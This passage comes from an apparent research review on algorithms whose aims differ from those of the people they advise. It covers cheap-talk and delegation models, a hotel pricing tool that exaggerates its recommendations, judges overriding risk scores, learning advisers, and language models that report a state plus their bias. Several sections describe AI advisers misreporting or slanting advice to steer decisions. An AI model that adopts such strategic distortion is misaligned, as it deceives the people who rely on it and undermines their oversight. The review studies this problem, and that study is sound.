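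Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and an attribute divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients in need, the AI reports this, and the designer gets 0.4. In the worst case, the smaller group is again exactly the patients in need, but the AI reports that none of them need treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This report matches the known total of 40%, so the designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

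She can limit the damage by choosing attributes that single out only a small group. With an attribute that isolates just under 20% of patients, a hostile AI can't get her to treat the other 80%, because half of them would have to need treatment and that would exceed the known total. The best and worst cases are then about 0.2 and −0.2. Her choice depends on how much weight she gives to the worst case, which one can read as the probability that the AI is hostile:

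- Below 1/3, she should provide the attribute that could identify everyone in need.
- Between 1/3 and 1/2, she should provide the attribute that isolates just under 20%.
- Above 1/2, she should provide nothing and treat nobody.

Fudenberg and Liang find that when fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients in a group need treatment, she should skip the middle option and switch from full trust to none at a weight of 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the options in between do equally well.

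Although the human makes every decision in this model, her final say gives her little protection. She acts on any report that passes the consistency check, much like the mechanical officer described earlier, and her safety comes from what she chose to reveal. The best case also assumes the most favorable possibility for how informative the attributes are, and the worst case assumes the least favorable. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment, which would include a bank's lending tool, for future work.

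*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) allows any degree of misalignment and lets the human be uncertain about it. It weighs an AI's alignment against its accuracy and its "reach", the range of problems and options it has access to. The human and the AI both maximise expected utility, and the human either delegates or decides alone.

Their main result is that a human willing to delegate every decision in a sufficiently rich set must agree, on learning the AI's beliefs and values, with its preferences between any two acts. If she disagreed about even one pair, she would regret delegating the choice between those two acts. With any bias above zero, for example, the loan officer would lose by letting the algorithm choose between "decide $m$" and "decide $m + b$". She can still gain from delegating some choices. In the uniform example without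 private information, letting the algorithm choose from the whole range of decisions is better for her than cheap talk, even with a bias as large as 0.29.

For a particular kind of decision, the human has to compare the expected results of delegating and deciding alone. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she decides alone, she always opens it and gets 2.00 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box before deciding. If he shared her preferences, delegating to him would give her 2.33 on average. But his payoff from opening is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, so delegating gives her 1.92 and she should decide for herself.

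Reach can matter even if Bob knows no more than Alice. In another example, Alice can open three boxes and averages 0.67 if she opens only those worth opening. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, and he averages 1.90. Alice would gain by delegating even if he kept 1 for himself each time. But greater reach can also expose her to worse problems than she would have met on her own. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn by trial and error which decisions to delegate, but note that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

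## How do people respond to recommendations from an algorithm with different aims?

The comparisons between advice and delegation assumed that the decision-maker infers the algorithm's objective and corrects for it exactly. Most research on advice-taking can't show whether people do this because, as Liu and Sinchaisri point out, it typically treats advisers as passive and non-strategic. The closest field evidence comes from hotels.

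### A pricing tool that exaggerates

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies nine hotels that get price recommendations from an independent company. The company's tool uses bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices to recommend a price for each room and arrival date. The hotel's manager sees the recommendation next to the current price. She can leave the price alone, accept the recommendation with one click, or open another screen and enter her own price. The data cover about 14 months and almost 6 million daily observations. The main analysis uses the 2 million where the manager's last price had matched the recommendation, so that old disagreements don't affect the results.

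Garcia and colleagues assume that the company and the manager both want the price that maximises the hotel's profit. The company charges a fixed fee, but it attracts customers by advertising how much its clients' revenues rise. The bias in the earlier sense is therefore zero. The conflict arises because changing a price takes the manager time and attention but requires no effort from the algorithm.

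Suppose a room's price is €100, and the tool's data imply that the best price is now €105. If the loss from a wrong price is the squared error, keeping the price at €100 means a loss of 25. The manager will keep it there if the effort of changing it is equivalent to a loss of 30. The company doesn't bear that effort, so it would rather she made the change. If the tool recommended €106, a manager who takes recommendations at face value would change the price to €106, because she would think that keeping it at €100 meant a loss of 36. The pricing loss would then fall from 25 to 1, although she would be worse off once her effort is included.

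A manager who knows that the tool exaggerates every change by a factor of 1.2 reads €106 as €105 and does nothing. The exaggeration no longer helps the company, but the company can't stop, because she would read an unexaggerated €105 as about €104.20 and react even less often. The bank and its officer had the same problem when they took turns. Here, copying limits the exaggeration. Managers often copy the recommended price even when they know it is exaggerated, because working out a better one takes more effort. Every further exaggeration makes those copied prices worse. In equilibrium, the company's gain from more frequent changes balances this loss.

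#### What the managers did

Managers changed the price for a given room and date about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once a week. The chance that a manager changed the price on any given day was below 1% if the recommendation hadn't changed since the last price change, and above 11% if it had changed by more than 10%.

When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly in 84% of cases, and in 95% of cases where the recommended change was more than 10%. When they entered their own price instead, a 1% change in the recommendation was associated with only a 0.72% change in the price.

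In most theories of advice, extreme recommendations are less convincing, so the rise from 84% to 95% needs an explanation. Garcia and colleagues write the best price change as

$$p^* = x + y + z,$$

where $x$ is what the tool knows, $y$ is what comes to the manager's mind once she thinks about the room, and $z$ is what she could find out with more work. She first sees the recommendation and knows how busy she is. If she decides to pay attention, she bears an attention cost and learns $y$. She can then copy the recommendation, or bear a further thinking cost, learn $z$ and set her own price.

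Considering a recommendation and working out a price herself both take the decision-maker's time. On a busy day, she considers only large recommended changes and is least willing to work out her own price. The changes she considers when she is inclined to copy are therefore disproportionately large.

Other patterns in the data suggest that time is the obstacle. One manager made 47% of her price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays. On days when managers copied the recommendations for at least a whole week of arrivals, they changed 118 prices on average, compared with 73 on other days.

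#### How large is the exaggeration?

Garcia and colleagues estimate that managers believe the tool exaggerates by a factor of 1.2. Passing on 0.72 of each recommended change would suggest a factor of 1/0.72, or 1.39, but the estimate is lower because the prices that managers enter by hand are not typical.

Suppose the tool recommends a price rise of 6%, and the manager discounts this to 5%. If her own information suggests adding 1 percentage point, the recommended 6% is right for her and she copies it. If her information suggests subtracting 3 points, she wants a 2% rise. Copying would miss that by 4 points, so she is more likely to set the price herself. The prices she sets herself come mostly from cases where her information contradicts the tool, so they make her look more sceptical of it than she is.

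The paper gives a range of 1.05 to 1.5 for the factor across hotels, but its estimates for individual hotels imply a range of 1.08 to 1.67.

The tool exaggerates rises and cuts by about the same amount, which is hard to reconcile with a constant bias. A tool designed to maximise revenue rather than profit, for example, would recommend prices that are too low. The data also show no sign of the cells that a partition equilibrium would produce, since hand-set prices rise smoothly and almost in a straight line with the recommendation. The model has no cells because it lets the company choose only a single exaggeration factor, but Garcia and colleagues calculate that a more flexible rule would reduce the company's loss by at most about half a percent.

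Garcia and colleagues had no access to the tool's code and could not see what the best price would have been, so they inferred the exaggeration factor from the managers' behaviour. They assumed that managers understand the tool correctly and that the company could not do better with a different factor. When they dropped the assumption about the company, the hotels' new estimates were closely correlated with the original ones but showed somewhat less exaggeration.

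The managers' scepticism may also have another cause. People tend to give their own opinion more weight than advice, which Liu and Sinchaisri call egocentric discounting. A manager who discounts all advice out of habit could look much like one who has recognised that the tool exaggerates. The agreement between the two sets of estimates is some evidence against this explanation, because a habit would not have to match the company's incentives at each hotel. Settling the question would require comparing the recommendations with prices known afterwards to have been best.

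#### Would automation price better?

Garcia and colleagues use the estimated model to simulate what would happen if the tool set the prices. Relative to a hotel that never changes its prices, managers with recommendations reduce the loss from mispricing by 1 to 2%, and full automation would reduce it by 4 to 36%. The table lists five of the nine hotels.

| Hotel | Exaggeration factor | Loss avoided by manager, before her effort | Loss avoided by manager, after her effort | Loss avoided by automation | Loss avoided by automation that still exaggerates |
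|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.16 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| C | 1.20 | 3.3% | 1.6% | 27.3% | 26.6% |
| G | 1.40 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 35.7% | 32.7% |
| H | 1.67 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| I | 1.08 | 1.7% | 0.6% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

About 80% of the gain from automation comes from changing prices more often, which managers rarely do. Removing the exaggeration accounts for about 10%, and processing information without effort for the other 10%. Strategic distortion is therefore a real but minor problem in these hotels.

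If the tool sets the price at its best estimate, the remaining loss is due entirely to information the tool lacks. The automation column therefore also shows how much of the variation in the best price the tool can predict, which is about 4% at hotel A and 36% at hotel G. The managers could discover the rest, but it usually isn't worth their time. An owner deciding whether to automate should therefore count only the private information that the manager would use.

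In a version of the model where costs vary more, so that managers more often have time to set prices themselves, the current arrangement beats automation as long as managers know enough. The simulation compares only the current arrangement and full automation. Some pricing companies let the algorithm change prices within a range and require approval for changes outside it. This would probably capture much of the gain from frequent changes and still let the manager step in on the largest ones, but Garcia and colleagues don't estimate it.

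### More trust than the theory predicts

Laboratory experiments can test the 1982 model more directly, because the experimenter sets the bias and sees every message. One participant, the sender, learns a number and sends a message about it to another, the receiver, who then chooses an action. Both know how their interests differ. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, found that messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But senders revealed more, and receivers relied on the messages more, than they would in the most informative equilibrium. The same excess of honesty and trust recurs in the literature surveyed by Blume, Lai and Lim (2020).

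The excess has several possible causes. Some senders may dislike lying, and some receivers may simply believe what they read. Others may reason only a step or two ahead, like a bank and an officer who stop after the second or third turn of the turn-by-turn game. For a tool like the bank's, the difference matters. Software designed to serve an objective has no reluctance to lie unless its owner builds it in, so only the receivers' half of the laboratory result carries over to it with any confidence. (The next section covers experiments with AI models as senders.)

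#### What a few credulous people do to the recommendations

*Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models an audience in which some receivers are naive and take messages at face value. As Garcia and colleagues summarise it, senders exaggerate until the gain from misleading sophisticated receivers equals the loss from misleading naive ones too far.

In the loan example, suppose a share $q$ of officers is credulous and takes every recommendation $n$ to be the true state, while the others know the recommendation rule. All officers have the same bias, $b$, and the algorithm can't tell the two groups apart. Suppose also that recommendations can be any number and that the algorithm understates every state by $k$.

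The strategic officers add $k$ back and decide $m + b$, which is $b$ too high for the algorithm. The credulous ones decide $m - k + b$, which is $k - b$ too low. Understating slightly more would lower both groups' decisions, because the strategic officers expect only $k$. The algorithm has no reason to change $k$ when the two errors, weighted by the size of each group, are equal:

$$(1-q)\,b = q\,(k-b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{b}{q}.$$

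With $b = 0.12$:

| Share of credulous officers | Understatement | Credulous officer's decision | Strategic officer's decision | Algorithm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.48 | $m - 0.36$ | $m + 0.12$ | 0.0432 |
| 50% | 0.24 | $m - 0.12$ | $m + 0.12$ | 0.0144 |
| 80% | 0.15 | $m - 0.03$ | $m + 0.12$ | 0.0036 |

The recommendations no longer group states into cells, so the strategic officers learn every state exactly. Such precise recommendations are credible here because understating further would push the credulous officers' decisions even further below the algorithm's ideal. This could explain why messages in laboratory experiments are both distorted and unusually informative.

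The average decision across all officers is $m$, the algorithm's ideal, whatever the share of credulous officers. With strategic officers alone, it would be $m + b$. But if fewer than half of the officers are credulous, the algorithm does worse than if it were committed to honest recommendations, in which case its loss would be 0.0144.

The credulous officers lose most when they are rare. When they make up 25% of officers, their loss is $0.48^2 = 0.23$, far more than the 0.083 they would lose by ignoring the tool if all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the scale stops at 0, the algorithm also can't understate low values by the full amount, so it gives many weak applicants the same recommendation, and the recommendations become partly vague again.

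In Garcia and colleagues' model, the hotel managers all know about the exaggeration and copy exaggerated prices only to save effort. To the company this looks much like credulity, but these managers would learn nothing new from a warning about the exaggeration, which would help a credulous officer.

### What overrides by judges can show

Courts provide a lot of data on overrides. Most studies of these data test whether overriding improves decisions, and they differ in how well they distinguish a judge's preferences from her private information.

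Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, evaluated risk scores in criminal sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations in ways that suggested "alternative objectives". The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

The clearest of these departures concerned young offenders in Virginia. The tool rated young people as high risk because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. According to The Washington Informer, judges still diverted them from prison, probably because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency and not because they misjudged the risk. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) adds that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool.

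This is fairly good evidence of a preference, since the judge and the tool both know the offender's age. A judge who had private information about individual offenders would be lenient to some young people and harsh to others. She would have little reason to favour young people as a group unless the tool overstated their risk. But the design doesn't measure private information, and what judges learn in court, such as whether an offender has a supportive family, may be reassuring more often when the offender is young.

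Racial gaps are harder to interpret. Albright finds that lenient bail recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, and links this to some judges following the recommendations more closely than others. Such a gap can arise without any judge treating the two groups differently, if the judges who see more Black defendants follow lenient recommendations less often.

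#### What randomisation adds

The Public Safety Assessment gives defendants awaiting trial two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that they will miss a court date and one for the risk that they will commit a new crime. A local table then converts the scores into a recommendation, such as release without conditions or electronic monitoring. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that this table usually reflects local policy goals and values, legal requirements and available resources. A judge who overrides the recommendation may therefore accept the scores and disagree only with the policy in the table.

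Researchers ran a randomised experiment with this tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses the experiment, and *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses it to look for better recommendation rules. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, reports that judges in the treatment group followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time.

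Random assignment makes the cases with and without the tool alike on average, even in what the judge learns privately, so comparing them shows how much the tool changes decisions. The comparison can't explain the other 30%, because a judge's preferences and private information affect her decisions in both groups. The 70% doesn't measure the tool's influence either, because it includes every case where she would have made the same decision without the tool.

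#### Comparing judges at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) comes closest to separating the two explanations. It studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

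Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants. Angelova and colleagues compare the misconduct rate among those she releases with what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The two rates are the same if the judge ranks defendants as the algorithm does and overrides its recommendations only because she prefers to release more people. Her rate is lower if she knows something useful that the algorithm doesn't, and higher if she responds to irrelevant details.

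Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Since the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, similar defendants come before both strict and lenient judges. Angelova and colleagues use defendants' misconduct rates under different judges to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if everyone below a given risk score had been released.

They find that 90% of the judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and nearly 70% do no better than they would by overriding at random. On average, overriding raises misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges do better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* gives the sample as 62 judges, so this group is about six people.

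Angelova and colleagues tested whether private information explains the difference by building a second algorithm that predicts each group's release decisions from the information in the file. The skilled judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that what they added was useful. The less skilled judges did worse than the predictions of their own decisions, so what they added was mostly noise. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

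In the terms of the earlier model, the method removes a constant bias, because being equally lenient to everyone changes only a judge's release rate, but it doesn't remove a bias that varies with what she sees. A judge who was deliberately lenient to the young would rank defendants differently from the algorithm and look unskilled, even if she understood their risk perfectly. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge this and find similar results within groups defined by race, age, education and the severity of the charge, so this kind of bias is unlikely to explain their main finding.

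The method suits bail because the judges have a single lawful aim. Angelova and colleagues note that it would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims and the algorithm's predictions often bear on only some of them. The Virginia judges are an example.

None of these studies shows whether judges take a tool's objective into account when they interpret its recommendations. The studies measure departures from a recommendation, but a judge can depart from one without considering why the tool made it. A test would have to change the tool's objective and check whether judges interpret the same score differently.

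### Slanted advice in experiments

Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, gave people deliberately slanted advice in an online experiment. The 129 participants acted as firms in groups of three and chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make.

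In equilibrium, each firm produces 24.75 units and earns about 613 per round. If all three cut production to 16.5, each earns about 817, and customers pay nearly twice the price. However, each firm has a reason to abandon the lower output, because if its rivals both produce 16.5, it earns the most, 1,089, by producing 33.

One group of participants got no advice. The others received a recommended quantity based on the best response to what their rivals had produced in the previous round. In a slanted version, the algorithm subtracted 8.25 units from this quantity, the difference between the equilibrium and collusive quantities. Participants knew whether their advice was individual or shared with the others, but not that it might be slanted. The slanted advice led to persistently lower output and to profits above the competitive level, while with unslanted individual advice, output converged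 stably on the equilibrium.

A strategic participant who knew about the slant and cared only about her own profit would have added the 8.25 back. These participants could not make that correction, so the experiment shows that hidden slant can influence decisions, but not that people are naive. They also had little reason to object, because the advice raised everyone's profits at the expense of imaginary customers. Someone who suspected the slant might have been happy to follow it. The stakes were low, since profits only bought tickets in a raffle for four £15 prizes. A stronger test would use advice that harms the people who follow it.

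People also choose which adviser to consult. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed each person three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same decision for a different reason. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite decision.

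When choosing whom to ask, participants picked the adviser that shared their values but not their decision 40% of the time, and each of the others roughly 30% of the time. When they considered using the advisers for new tasks, their choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from this adviser towards the fully aligned one. The share who chose no adviser rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% for letting an adviser act on their behalf.

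This shift is consistent with the model. Someone who keeps the final say can correct for an honest adviser's different aim, so a mismatch does her little harm and another perspective may be useful. If the adviser acts for her, she bears the full effect of the difference. But the tasks were hypothetical, and a short questionnaire only roughly measures what someone would want in a particular dilemma. The study measured which adviser people chose but not whether its advice changed their decisions.

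### How strategic are people?

People seem to be partly strategic, and how strategic they are probably depends on their experience and how much attention they can spare. The hotel managers had used the tool for a long time and had their own income at stake. When they set prices by hand, they scaled the recommendations down by roughly the right amount, but they copied the recommended number in 84% of their price changes. The participants in the market experiment worked with the algorithm for only about 20 minutes. They lacked the information to correct for its slant and had little reason to do so.

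The tool's owner can therefore expect more control in the short run than in equilibrium, especially over decisions that people make quickly. But it can't expect people to follow every recommendation. *Man and machine* mentions a 2019 laboratory study in which people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. People who ignore advice are neither credulous nor strategic, and the tool's objective doesn't affect their decisions.

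The model's assumption that preferences stay fixed may also be too strong. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, analysed a randomised trial of algorithmic advice on prescription drug insurance. The advice changed both what people believed about the plans and how they valued the plans' features. Cowgill and Stevenson included such changes in preferences among the exceptions to their argument against slanted predictions. If a tool can gradually change what the loan officer wants, it can reduce $b$ itself. Bundorf and colleagues also found that the people whose choices the advice would have changed most were less likely to want it. Studies of volunteers may therefore understate how much a compulsory tool would influence people.

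The most useful experiment would tell some participants what the algorithm is designed to achieve and leave the others to guess. Existing work on disclosure has looked at accuracy instead. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of AI advice on detecting lies, reasons that learning an AI's true accuracy should change how much someone relies on it only if it changes her view of whether the AI is better than she is. If she thinks she is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 55% of the time, she has a reason to follow it if she learns that its accuracy is 70%, but not if she learns that it is 58%.

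Disclosing an algorithm's objective should have a different effect, because it changes what a recommendation means. If participants in the market experiment had been told that the advice was 8.25 units too low to maximize their own profit, those who responded mechanically would have kept producing the same amount, while those who responded strategically would have added 8.25 units. Participants told only that the advice was slanted, but not by how much, would probably have relied on it less.

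## Do learning algorithms behave like the adviser in the model?

The adviser in the 1982 model knows how the decision-maker will react to every message and always sends the one that is best for the adviser. Real software is more likely to learn what works by trying messages and recording the results. An algorithm that learns this way might never reach the model's equilibrium, or might do better than it.

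The studies in this section use the 1982 setup, where the decision-maker's ideal equals the state and the adviser's ideal is $b$ higher. In the loan example, the officer is now stricter than the adviser, and the high recommendations are the vague ones.

### An adviser that learns from rewards

*The Algorithmic Advantage* replaces the adviser with a program that uses Q-learning, one of the simplest methods for learning from rewards. The program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each message. Each entry is an estimate of the payoff from sending that message in that state. After every case, the program moves the entry it has just used a small step towards the payoff it received:

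$$\text{new estimate} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{old estimate} + \alpha \times \text{payoff}.$$

In the simulations $\alpha = 0.05$, so an estimate of −0.040 followed by a payoff of −0.010 becomes −0.0385.

The program chooses messages almost at random at first, then gradually concentrates on those it estimates to be best. It never stops choosing some messages at random, though in the simulations that share falls to one in a thousand.

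The decision-maker knows the program's current recommendation rule, including how often it experiments, and best-responds in every period. She doesn't try to influence what it learns. She can't tell whether a particular message is an experiment, so when the program tries a different message for one applicant, she reacts as she would to any other applicant with that message. The program therefore learns what it gains from misreporting a single case, but not how she would react if it changed its whole rule, which makes the model one of cheap talk rather than commitment.

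If learning settles on a single rule, that rule must be close to an equilibrium of the original game.

### When both sides want the same thing

With no bias, the original game has many equilibria, from full revelation to none, but learning rules out the uninformative ones. Suppose the officer ignores the recommendations and decides 0.50 for everyone. By chance, the program sends one message slightly more often for applicants at 0.80 than for others. Her response to that message rises a little above 0.50, so the program's payoff from sending it increases for applicants at 0.80 and decreases for those at 0.20. The program then sends it more often for applicants at 0.80 and less often for those at 0.20, which raises her response further.

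The same process limits which other rules can last. *The Algorithmic Advantage* proves that a lasting rule can group only neighbouring states, that adjacent groups can differ in size by at most one state, and that the middle state must stand alone. The middle state must stand alone because the program experiments. If the program sends a message only at random, the officer learns nothing from it and responds with 0.50. That response is exactly right for an applicant at 0.50, so the program learns to send the message for that applicant.

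With 21 states, the least informative rule that meets these conditions has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle state. The officer's decisions still reflect 98% of the variance in the state, and the two sides achieve the same share of the possible gain from communication. This minimum gets closer to 100% as the number of states grows.

The simulation results match the theory. Programs that started with uninformative messages ended between 98.0% and 99.5%, and those that started with full revelation ended between 98.5% and 99.7%. None ended with full revelation, even though it would have been best for both sides.

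Experimentation explains this too, because it makes the officer cautious. Suppose the program reports every state honestly but sends a random message 20% of the time. When the officer receives the message for 0.10, her best response is

$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.18.$$

This decision is 0.08 too high for both sides. If the program sends the message for 0 instead, she decides 0.10, which is exactly right. The program therefore learns to exaggerate how weak this applicant is. The message for 0 then covers several states, so she responds to it even more cautiously, and large groups form at both ends of the scale.

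With 21 states, this kind of exaggeration benefits some applicants once more than about 5% of messages are random. In the simulations, the final share of random messages is far lower, but by then the groups have formed and are stable. If the program reduces its experimentation very slowly, it nearly always escapes these groups and ends with full revelation.

### When they disagree

With a bias, the learning program has no stable rule at all. *The Algorithmic Advantage* proves this for any bias larger than half the distance between neighbouring states, or 0.025 with 21 states. (Below that, even the smallest lie would overshoot.)

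For example, with $b = 0.12$, there is an equilibrium where "low" covers the states from 0 to 0.25 and leads to a decision of 0.125, while "high" covers the rest and leads to 0.65. This equilibrium needs only two of the 21 messages, but the algorithm still occasionally sends the other 19 as experiments. The officer learns nothing from these spare messages and responds to them with a decision of 0.50. For an applicant at 0.40, the algorithm's ideal decision is 0.52. Sending "high" leads to a decision 0.13 away from that ideal, while a spare message leads to one only 0.02 away, so the algorithm starts using the spare message and the equilibrium breaks down.

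A perfectly rational adviser could avoid this by using the spare messages as synonyms for "low" and "high", each with the right frequency. The program can't maintain those frequencies because small differences in how it uses the synonyms grow as it learns.

Simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2 all end in cycles. The program puts the highest states into one or more stable groups. Below a cutoff, it comes close to giving each state its own message, but the meanings of these messages keep shifting:

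- Suppose $b = 0.10$ and a message currently stands for applicants at 0.20. This is the algorithm's ideal decision for applicants at 0.10, so the program starts sending the message for them too.
- The officer's response to the message falls to 0.15. The algorithm's ideal for applicants at 0.20 is 0.30, so the program moves them to a higher message, and the same thing happens further up.
- The message that once stood for the weakest applicants falls almost out of use. The officer treats it as uninformative and responds with about 0.50, so the program starts using it for applicants nearer the middle, and the sequence begins again.

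The constant change does the officer little harm, because in this model she always knows what each message currently means. In the simulations, both sides do better on average than in the best equilibrium of the 1982 game.

The program still cannot change the officer's average decision. Both sides benefit only because she gets more information, and a bank that committed to honest recommendations would do at least as well.

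*The Algorithmic Advantage* concludes that a designer who can't commit should leave the recommendations to a learning program, even if the designer could calculate the best equilibrium. The right amount of experimentation is harder to choose, because reducing it slowly helps when the two sides agree but makes the adviser worse off when there is a bias. A designer who isn't sure whether there is a bias may therefore prefer to reduce experimentation faster.

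The high payoffs under a bias were found in simulations, not proved, and each simulation runs for ten million rounds. A lender with 100,000 applications a year would need a century to reach that number, and its applicants and officers would change long before then. Practical systems learn faster by generalising across similar cases, but the theorems don't cover such systems.

### When both sides learn

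In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let the decision-maker learn by trial and error too. She keeps her own table of estimated payoffs for each decision after each message. Their main simulations use six states, six messages and eleven possible decisions, with 1,000 runs at each level of bias.

Here learning does settle down. Most runs end close to an equilibrium, nearly always one that groups neighbouring states, and less information gets through as the bias rises. The result depends on the size of the bias:

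| Bias | What the theory allows | Where the programs end up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Many equilibria, including full revelation | Full revelation only near zero, then less and less informative equilibria |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | A few informative equilibria | The most informative one or the next best |
| Above 0.3 | Only the uninformative equilibrium | The uninformative equilibrium |

At small biases, the programs communicate less than they could. Because the states are 0.2 apart, honesty is an equilibrium for any bias below 0.1. But by a bias of about 0.05, the programs have already moved to a less informative equilibrium, which is the best one available only when the bias is above 0.1.

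The two studies probably reach different conclusions about stability because their decision-makers treat unused messages differently. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, she always responds to them with 0.50, which gives the program an incentive to use them. Condorelli and Furlan gave the adviser three more messages than it needed and found that the decision-maker's learned responses to the redundant ones gave the adviser no incentive to send them. A human officer who has rarely seen a particular score may not respond by treating the applicant as average, so either pattern seems possible in a bank.

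More experimentation brings the two programs closer to the most informative equilibrium, but when the decision-maker best-responds, reducing experimentation more slowly hurts the biased adviser.

In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the decision-maker did worse than she would have by ignoring the messages, and the adviser did better. This can't happen to someone who best-responds with correct beliefs, since she can always ignore the messages. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect it arises because several decisions can be equally good for her. If the result held up, it would mean that a loan officer who learns only from her own results could end up worse off with the tool than without it.

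### Language models as advisers

Language models learn mostly from text, and their training needn't include any game like this one. In an unreviewed preprint, Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested how eight of them played it. Each prompt gave the model the state, the bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked for a single message. The study used 200 states at each of five biases from 0 to 0.12, under several wordings, totaling 39,569 calls. A statistical program, rather than a person, estimated the state from each message after being fitted to other messages from the same model under the same conditions.

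The models reported the state exactly when there was no bias, and mostly reported the state plus the bias when there was one. For example, they reported a state of 0.60 as 0.72 when $b = 0.12$. At $b = 0.01$, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

The next table shows how much the messages revealed, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for the exact state. It leaves out one model, Llama 3.3, because 16% of its replies did not follow the required format.

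| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The preprint's title calls these advisers truthful, which is too generous because they exaggerate. A receiver who knows about the added 0.12 can subtract it and recover all of the adviser's information, but one who takes "0.72" at face value makes exactly the adviser's ideal decision. The experiment used only a receiver that had learned to correct for the exaggeration, so it can't show whether people would mostly correct for it or mostly take the messages at face value.

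#### Could the models play the equilibrium?

In another test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium divides the scale into. For $b = 0.12$ there are two, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did.

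This doesn't prove that the reasoning models derived the intervals, because the formula is standard and was very likely in their training data. The researchers also gave the models an impossibly high number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 had given correct intervals in 65% to 80% of its messages when it had the right number, but when it had the wrong one it mostly produced labels such as "Interval 9". In the first test, it may have calculated the intervals or reproduced a known pattern for the number it was given.

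An error in the analysis almost hid the difference between the two kinds of model. The original decoder took the first number in each message and treated it as a linear function of the state. This worked for messages like "0.72", but once the models began to describe intervals, the decoder put the 7 from "Interval 7" on the same scale as the 0.51 from "between 0.51 and 0.74". GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium at $b = 0.01$ in 80% of its messages, yet the decoder found only two groups and an information score of 0.17. A corrected decoder, which treats each type of message separately, found six groups and a score of 0.54.

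The researchers also checked the text directly for correct intervals, without estimating anything. That check is the better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the decoder.

#### Why honesty paid

Knowing the number of intervals made the models' own results worse in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, because the statistical receiver adapts to whatever rule the model uses. The model is therefore like an adviser bound to a fixed rule, who does best by telling the truth when the bias is constant.

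The models therefore had nothing to gain from being vague, and their openness doesn't show what they would do if vagueness benefited them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would test this next. The experiment would need a receiver whose reactions are fixed before the model chooses its message, so that the model could gain by departing from what the receiver expects.

### People who think ahead

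In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, the decision-maker cares only about the current case. The paper justifies this by assuming that she is one of many people using the same program, so her choices don't noticeably affect what it learns. This seems reasonable for a tool trained on hundreds of officers together, but less so for one that adapts to each officer separately.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies people who act now to change what an algorithm recommends later. The setting is a media platform that tries to maximise the time people spend on it. Some users benefit more from calm music while they work, but they listen for longer once they start playing a favourite singer. The platform therefore prefers to recommend the singer. Users can decide whether to start listening, but not how long they will continue.

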